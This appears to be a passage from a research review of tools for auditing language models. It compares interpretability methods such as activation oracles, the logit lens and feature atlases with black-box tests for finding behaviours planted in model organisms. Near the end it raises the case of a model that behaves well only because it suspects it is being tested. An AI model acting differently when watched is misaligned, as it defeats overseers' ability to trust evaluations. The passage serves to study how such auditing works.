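Some researchers defend activation-reading tools as a source of ideas to test rather than a way to choose between them. Karvonen and colleagues tested this defence with four examples from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' work on natural-language autoencoders, including the unexpected Russian answers and the misreported calculation. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without revealing the cause. For every behaviour, each model included the cause that the autoencoder had helped to find in its first three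 guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier, but the test suggests that an auditor should ask a language model for ideas before using a more elaborate tool.

### Artificial training, small models and weak tool use

Pando and AuditBench both rely on planted behaviour, which may be unusually easy to detect from activations. Karvonen and colleagues point out that narrow training can leave traces of a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an investigator only has to look for something out of place. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, so a tool would be expected to mention it anyway. This could explain why activation oracles helped on some models in AuditBench but not in CHIVE.

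Artificial training can also make internal tools look worse than they are. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that the general conversation scores of 80 of Pando's car models were 86% of the original Gemma model's. They retrained the models on the same rules with a different method, which restored much of the lost quality, and reran nine interpretability tools. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models that had recovered the most general knowledge and conversational ability.

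They found a similar pattern in 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which also found that interpretability results depend strongly on how researchers train their test models. The correlation between a model's general knowledge and the success of the logit lens was 0.76. These correlations don't show that the logit lens would beat black-box methods on undamaged models, but they make its poor result in Pando less conclusive.

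Model size is a weaker objection. Pando's models have about 2 billion weights, but AuditBench's have 70 billion and CHIVE's main target has 27 billion. None is as capable as the best commercial models at the end of 2026, so the results might not carry over to them. The three studies show no obvious trend in favour of internal tools, although their tasks differ too much for a proper comparison.

Poor use of the tools explains some of the results in AuditBench, where the investigator was a small model that often ignored useful evidence, but it explains less elsewhere. Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent spend about 25 hours on 78 attempts to make better use of internal information. On models with misleading explanations, the agent's best version scored 79.5% and RelP scored 78.7%. Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 work overnight on the prompts and settings for their three tools, but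 none of the tools became useful.

Newer tools may do better. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a method that learns a shared set of features from several familiar models and uses it to look for anything unusual in a new one. The method ranked a planted mechanism first in all six tests. In a comparison on one family of models, two other ways of finding features failed to do so. The method clearly improves on earlier internal tools, but the comparison didn't include black-box methods.

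There is also some evidence that internal access can reveal what an ordinary black-box test misses. Cyberey and colleagues used steering to find gender bias in credit decisions, although a black-box test with strongly gendered names found it too.

Internal tools would be most valuable for questions that no change to the prompt can settle, such as whether a model behaved well only because of an unspoken suspicion that it was being tested. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic already uses them for such questions in its safety reports, with warnings about how far to trust the results. Nobody knows the correct answers to these questions, so researchers have to test the tools on easier ones first. A tool that fails on the easier questions may still be useful on the harder ones, but auditors have less reason to trust its results.
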